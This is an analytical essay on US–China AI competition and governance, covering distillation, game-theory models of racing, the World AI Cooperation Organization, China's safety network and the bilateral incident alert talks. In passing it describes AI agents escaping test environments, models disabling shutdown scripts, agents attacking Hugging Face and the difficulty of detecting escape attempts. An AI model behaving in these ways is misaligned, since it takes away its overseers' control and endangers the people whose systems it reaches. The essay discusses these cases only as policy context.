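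ByteDance offers a cleaner comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July not to distil other companies' models. He acknowledged that the company was falling behind because of this policy, which suggests that distillation helps. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he reasoned that a company copying Claude could keep closing the gap but could hardly overtake it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* also cites The Information's explanation that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

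ByteDance can wait because it has large revenues from other businesses, while a start-up that fell behind might not survive. Two Chinese companies can therefore make opposite choices for financial reasons. If ByteDance becomes independent, however, an American slowdown will affect China less than present estimates suggest.

### Whether losing the lead would be worse

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because the Chinese Communist Party is the authoritarian regime best able to use it to entrench its power. Amodei adds in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". On this view, an authoritarian state with the strongest AI would be even more dangerous than a careless American lab.

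Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A lead could mean a slightly better model for two months or an overwhelming advantage for years, and Bauschard asks how a brief, slight lead would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant, nobody could assume that the United States would still control it.

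People can agree on every fact about Chinese labs and still disagree about this premise. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 6 percent and raise the chance of China taking the lead from 10 to 25 percent. Because it would remove 4 percentage points of one risk and add 15 of the other, slowing down would be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were less than about a quarter as bad as the catastrophe (4 ÷ 15 = 0.27). Someone who expects a brief, narrow lead will probably accept that trade, while someone who expects permanent Chinese domination will refuse it.

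People who invoke the race with China do not always act as if every month mattered. Sacks said every month mattered when he put the US lead at six to nine months, but he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, as 80,000 Hours points out. Others use the objection against measures that would barely slow anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists proposals such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can help with mass-casualty attacks, and describes them as relatively cheap. A company could do all of these and lose far less than seven months.

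### A race between identical players

The United States and China could both race even if neither is reckless. In the game below, each country chooses whether to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
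| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

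These payoffs fit Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins. They don't fit the belief that a country racing alone might still lose control of its own AI. For someone who holds that belief, the best outcome is for both to hold back:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the best choice depends on what each side expects of the other. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. The expected payoffs are:

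- holding back: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back and racing are worth the same when *p* is one half, and holding back is better when *p* is higher. At 60 percent, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6. At 40 percent, holding back is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4.

The two players in this game have the same values, fear the same accident and would both prefer to hold back together. If each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other will hold back, both will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that its mistrust was right. Mistrust can therefore produce a race between countries with identical research cultures, so a race is not evidence that either culture is careless.

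The United States and China are less alike than these players, mainly because the United States leads and China follows. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China might rank racing alone above joint restraint even if it feared accidents just as much. China would then have the payoffs from the first table and the United States those from the second. China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States, expecting this, would race too. The Chinese analysts who accuse American companies of locking in their advantage are describing this problem, and an American company in second place would have the same reason to object to a freeze.

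The 50 percent threshold would also fall if China depended heavily on American models, because the United States would then lose less by holding back alone. Raising the payoff for holding back alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers the threshold to one third, so the United States could hold back with less confidence that China would do the same. Inspections would give each country better grounds for its estimate of *p*, which it compares with the threshold. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this between American companies. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on METR, the American group he names as an example, unless evaluators they trusted had similar access, and American officials would want the same inside Chinese labs.

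## China–US talks and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China and the United States would each need some reason to trust the other before agreeing to limit their AI development. Their leaders began official talks about AI risks in 2026, and China founded an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Both governments insist that humans must keep control of AI, but they may not mean the same thing by control.

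### What Xi Jinping said about control

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He spoke moments after President Trump had attacked Beijing in a prime-time television broadcast (SCMP, 2026). Xi renewed China's commitment to open-source AI and warned of "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*).

The two messages are hard to combine, because nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer concluded that Xi was not yet ready to give up open source despite the risks, partly because its popularity abroad could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. October's draft export controls partly match her prediction. They would require a licence to publish the largest models, though it would normally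 be granted.

According to Rebecca Arcesati in the same forum, Xi was not previously known to have mentioned loss of control as a danger specific to AI. He also separated "inherent" risks, which arise within an AI system, from "secondary" ones. Graylin and colleagues report that one leading safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

Arcesati is more cautious. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggests a broader idea of control, in which people keep their own judgement and power as machines do more of their thinking. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) offers a harsher interpretation, that human control in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the internet regulator.

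An agent that escapes its test environment is out of control in all of these senses, while a chatbot that obeys its user and criticises the Party is out of control only in Chatham House's sense. Chatham House cites no passage of the speech for its interpretation, though the filing system gives it some support. The safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September describes models disabling a shutdown script, so Chinese officials also use the term as engineers do. Negotiators could agree on rules for escaping agents without settling the wider meaning, whereas a general promise to keep AI "under human control" would let each government apply its own definition.

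### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, but details were still sparse late that year, according to AI Safety in China. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, which is headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. Chatham House describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, a loose use of the term, since Graylin's list includes Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

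WAICO's main stated purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI through training and better access to computing power and data. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

This emphasis matches what many governments want. Ten days before the signing, the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Graylin reports that most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity. A government with no frontier lab has good reason to worry more about doing without AI than about losing control of it, so its priorities may reflect its position in the AI race more than its culture.

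Graylin thinks that WAICO's aims are partly competitive but that Western governments should engage with it anyway. If they stay away, China will lead the work of helping poorer countries with AI. He suggests Western governments could become observers, send specialists to help write testing standards, and connect WAICO's programmes to a fund the UN has proposed for similar purposes. Cheap Chinese models and free training are reason enough to join for a country that cannot afford the leading American models.

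The main objection to WAICO is that it could spread Chinese information controls. Chinese officials understand AI safety largely as control over content, so Western participation might make that approach look respectable. At the July conference, China's internet regulator issued an initiative on AI agents with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". A government could use that principle to defend censorship. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing would honour such diversity when its own political preferences were at stake. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is developing with its own government data and minority languages.

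The objection is still mostly a prediction, because the programmes Xi announced concern training and access rather than rules on content. Chinese models can also carry political limits abroad without WAICO, as DeepSeek's and Zhipu's answers about Uyghur culture showed. WAICO could make more difference by influencing officials. If its courses taught regulators to copy the Chinese filing tests, including the political questions, the critics would have much stronger evidence.

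In November the United States signed a declaration with nine partner countries, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, to protect sensitive AI technology and supply chains. China's foreign ministry replied that nobody should form exclusive "small circles" in AI, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). Neither this group nor the World AI Cooperation Organization includes both China and the United States, so neither can settle a rule between them.

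### A safety institute without a test laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its Chinese name translates more literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first. Its leading figures are Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua University.

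The association introduced itself to foreigners in Paris in February 2025, on the sidelines of an international AI summit. Beijing usually prefers to negotiate through the UN, but the association gives foreign safety institutes a recognised Chinese partner outside it. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of government support credible, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. This ambiguity may be useful in informal talks, because Fu Ying can explore an idea with foreigners without committing the state to it.

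The British government built its institute as a new public body with its own testers, while China formed a network of existing institutes. Singer and colleagues suggest several reasons for China's approach. With a network, the state does not have to choose one institute over the others, some of which already test models. A network also lets China join international discussions without imposing binding safety tests on its developers while it is relying on AI for economic growth. One member is an industrial development centre under the industry ministry that has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues think it may be there to balance the safety specialists.

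Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, argues that foreigners were asking the wrong question when they kept asking where China's safety institute was. In his view, the work is divided between Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds the tools for testing models, and institutes in Beijing, which work out which risks matter and what the standards should be.

But the Shanghai laboratory trains its own models, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release. The British institute also depends on companies' consent, but it does not develop competing models. If American officials want to compare test results with China, they will have to deal with several organisations, some of which have an interest in the outcome.

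### What the scientists agreed

Some Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on specific dangers before their governments resumed talks. Yao, Zhang Yaqin (also of Tsinghua), Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in England in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems. They said no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or persistently deceive its makers. In Venice that September, they called on governments to set up authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents.

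These statements are good evidence that specialists can describe the same danger in terms precise enough to use, despite differences in language and culture, but they are weak evidence about Chinese or American researchers in general. The participants had accepted invitations to discuss catastrophic risks, and people who thought the subject foolish were unlikely to attend. The Moonshot technicians who called safety research "overrated" had at least as much influence over a frontier model as most of the professors who signed.

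A signature is also weak evidence of how urgent the signatory considers the problem. Zhang Yaqin helped to convene the dialogues, yet he said in December 2025 that AI was at least 20 years from matching humans. He and a colleague who expects it in three years can support the same red line but disagree about whether it justifies much sacrifice now.

The scientists' meetings and CnAISDA are not independent signs of Chinese concern either, since Yao and Fu have taken part in both. Singer and colleagues think this circle may have influenced Xi's thinking. If so, its statements matter more as a way for ideas to reach the leadership than as a sample of opinion.

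### The official dialogue

The first official China–US talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because the two governments sent different kinds of people. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the AI talks stopped for two years.

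Both governments have at times been unwilling to discuss AI safety. A former American official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the Biden administration "a cold shoulder", partly out of anger about export controls. The Trump administration later dismissed the subject entirely at first. These reversals came too quickly for a change in either country's research culture to explain them.

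The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also run the two countries' trade negotiations, took charge of the dialogue.

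China and the US held the first round of talks in New York in September. Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents and kept chip controls off the agenda, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to set up the alert channel and to hold another round in November.

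The US and Chinese governments used different terms for the talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used only "artificial intelligence".

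The choice of words could affect what the two countries promise. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a future machine far more capable than any human, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. A promise about SI might therefore cover a targeting system an army already uses, or only a machine nobody has built.

This became a practical issue when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed SI should not launch major military actions without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally, calling for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.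 Neither country can see inside the other's military command systems, so the promise depends on trust.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. The latest confirmed meeting is the one in Shenzhen. On 21 November, the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November.

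Linking the AI talks to trade gives them powerful sponsors but also exposes them to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel draws on experience as an American diplomat to warn that earlier efforts turned into sessions for airing grievances or failed over unrelated issues.

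Each side doubts the other's motives. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends narrow talks backed by maximum pressure through export controls. Chinese participants told Graylin that they would cooperate but doubted that Washington would keep its promises. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, who thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent has said much the same, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

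### An agreement on criminal misuse

China and the United States would both gain from an agreement to keep their companies' models from helping terrorists or criminals make biological or chemical weapons, since a model from either country could help an attacker in the other. Graylin found that Chinese regulators currently pay little attention to such misuse, but he considers it a more promising subject for talks than loss of control.

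American officials can test many of China's best models fairly easily because they can download the weights without permission. This partly makes up for the safety results that Chinese companies do not publish. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer Claude or GPT-6 Astra for download, and they do not officially serve users in China, so the US government would have to arrange access for Chinese testers.

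The two countries would also need to agree on how much testing is enough. If a tester sends a model *n* varied requests and gets no dangerous answer, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*:

| Requests with no dangerous answer | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A set of 30 requests, the number the US standards centre uses in its hacking test, would therefore be far too small for a weapons test. The calculation also holds only if the requests resemble those a real attacker would send. Each country could write its own requests and keep them secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass the test and criminals could not learn from it.

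Open weights make such an agreement easier to check but harder to keep. A Chinese model might refuse all 3,000 requests when American officials tested it, then answer them after someone retrained it. The two governments could require developers to remove dangerous knowledge before publishing weights, but this would burden Chinese labs more because they publish more of their best models, and Beijing might see it as an attack on its open-source strategy. American officials would reject any list of harms that included political speech, so the agreement would have to name the weapons it covered.

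Cyberattacks are a harder subject because both governments use hacking for espionage and want to keep that ability while denying it to criminals. Tight restrictions can also hinder defenders. Kristy Loke, another of Graylin's co-authors, writes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 helped defend Hugging Face against an attack by OpenAI's agents because an American model had refused to. Online fraud may be an easier place to start, since Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries' cooperation against it had produced good results.

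### An agreement on loss of control

AI agents that spread across the internet would endanger both countries, whoever had built them. But in July, Graylin judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to succeed, because Chinese regulators were concerned mainly with information security and content. He also found that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. Chinese officials have since written about it in much more detail, though there is less evidence that the labs' priorities have changed.

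Checking compliance would be much harder than for misuse. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests inside the companies, and downloading a finished model reveals little about what it did during training. Inspectors would need to see internal records and perhaps the computers themselves, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing secrets. There is also no reliable test of whether a model will try to escape.

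The alert channel requires less, but a government can pass on only what it knows. Because American reporting laws for AI are mostly state laws, Beijing may learn of some incidents at Chinese companies sooner than Washington learns of those at American ones. But American incidents are more likely to become public, so American officials would have fewer ways than their Chinese counterparts to check whether the other side had left something out.

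The two governments have also not said when they would use the channel. Ten days before the planned November round, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments would need a threshold somewhere between reporting every failed test, which would reveal their companies' weaknesses, and waiting for a disaster, when a warning would come too late.

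Graylin describes a proposal from the Shanghai conference modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to stop their warships and aircraft from colliding, while remaining enemies and without needing a common legal system. Under the proposal, China and the United States would agree on categories of AI incident, a standard report form and thresholds for sending it. A large weakness of the comparison is that nobody outside a lab can see an AI agent misbehave in a test, whereas a Soviet captain could see an American destroyer coming.

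That weakness matters less once an agent enters a system in the other country. If a Chinese lab's agent broke into an American hospital's computers, the hospital could discover the intrusion itself, and officials could compare its findings with the Chinese report. China would also have reason to send an alert quickly, because American officials might otherwise mistake the accident for a state attack. Bessent has said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a government could describe a deliberate attack as a runaway test, so the country receiving the alert would want to see the lab's records before believing the explanation.
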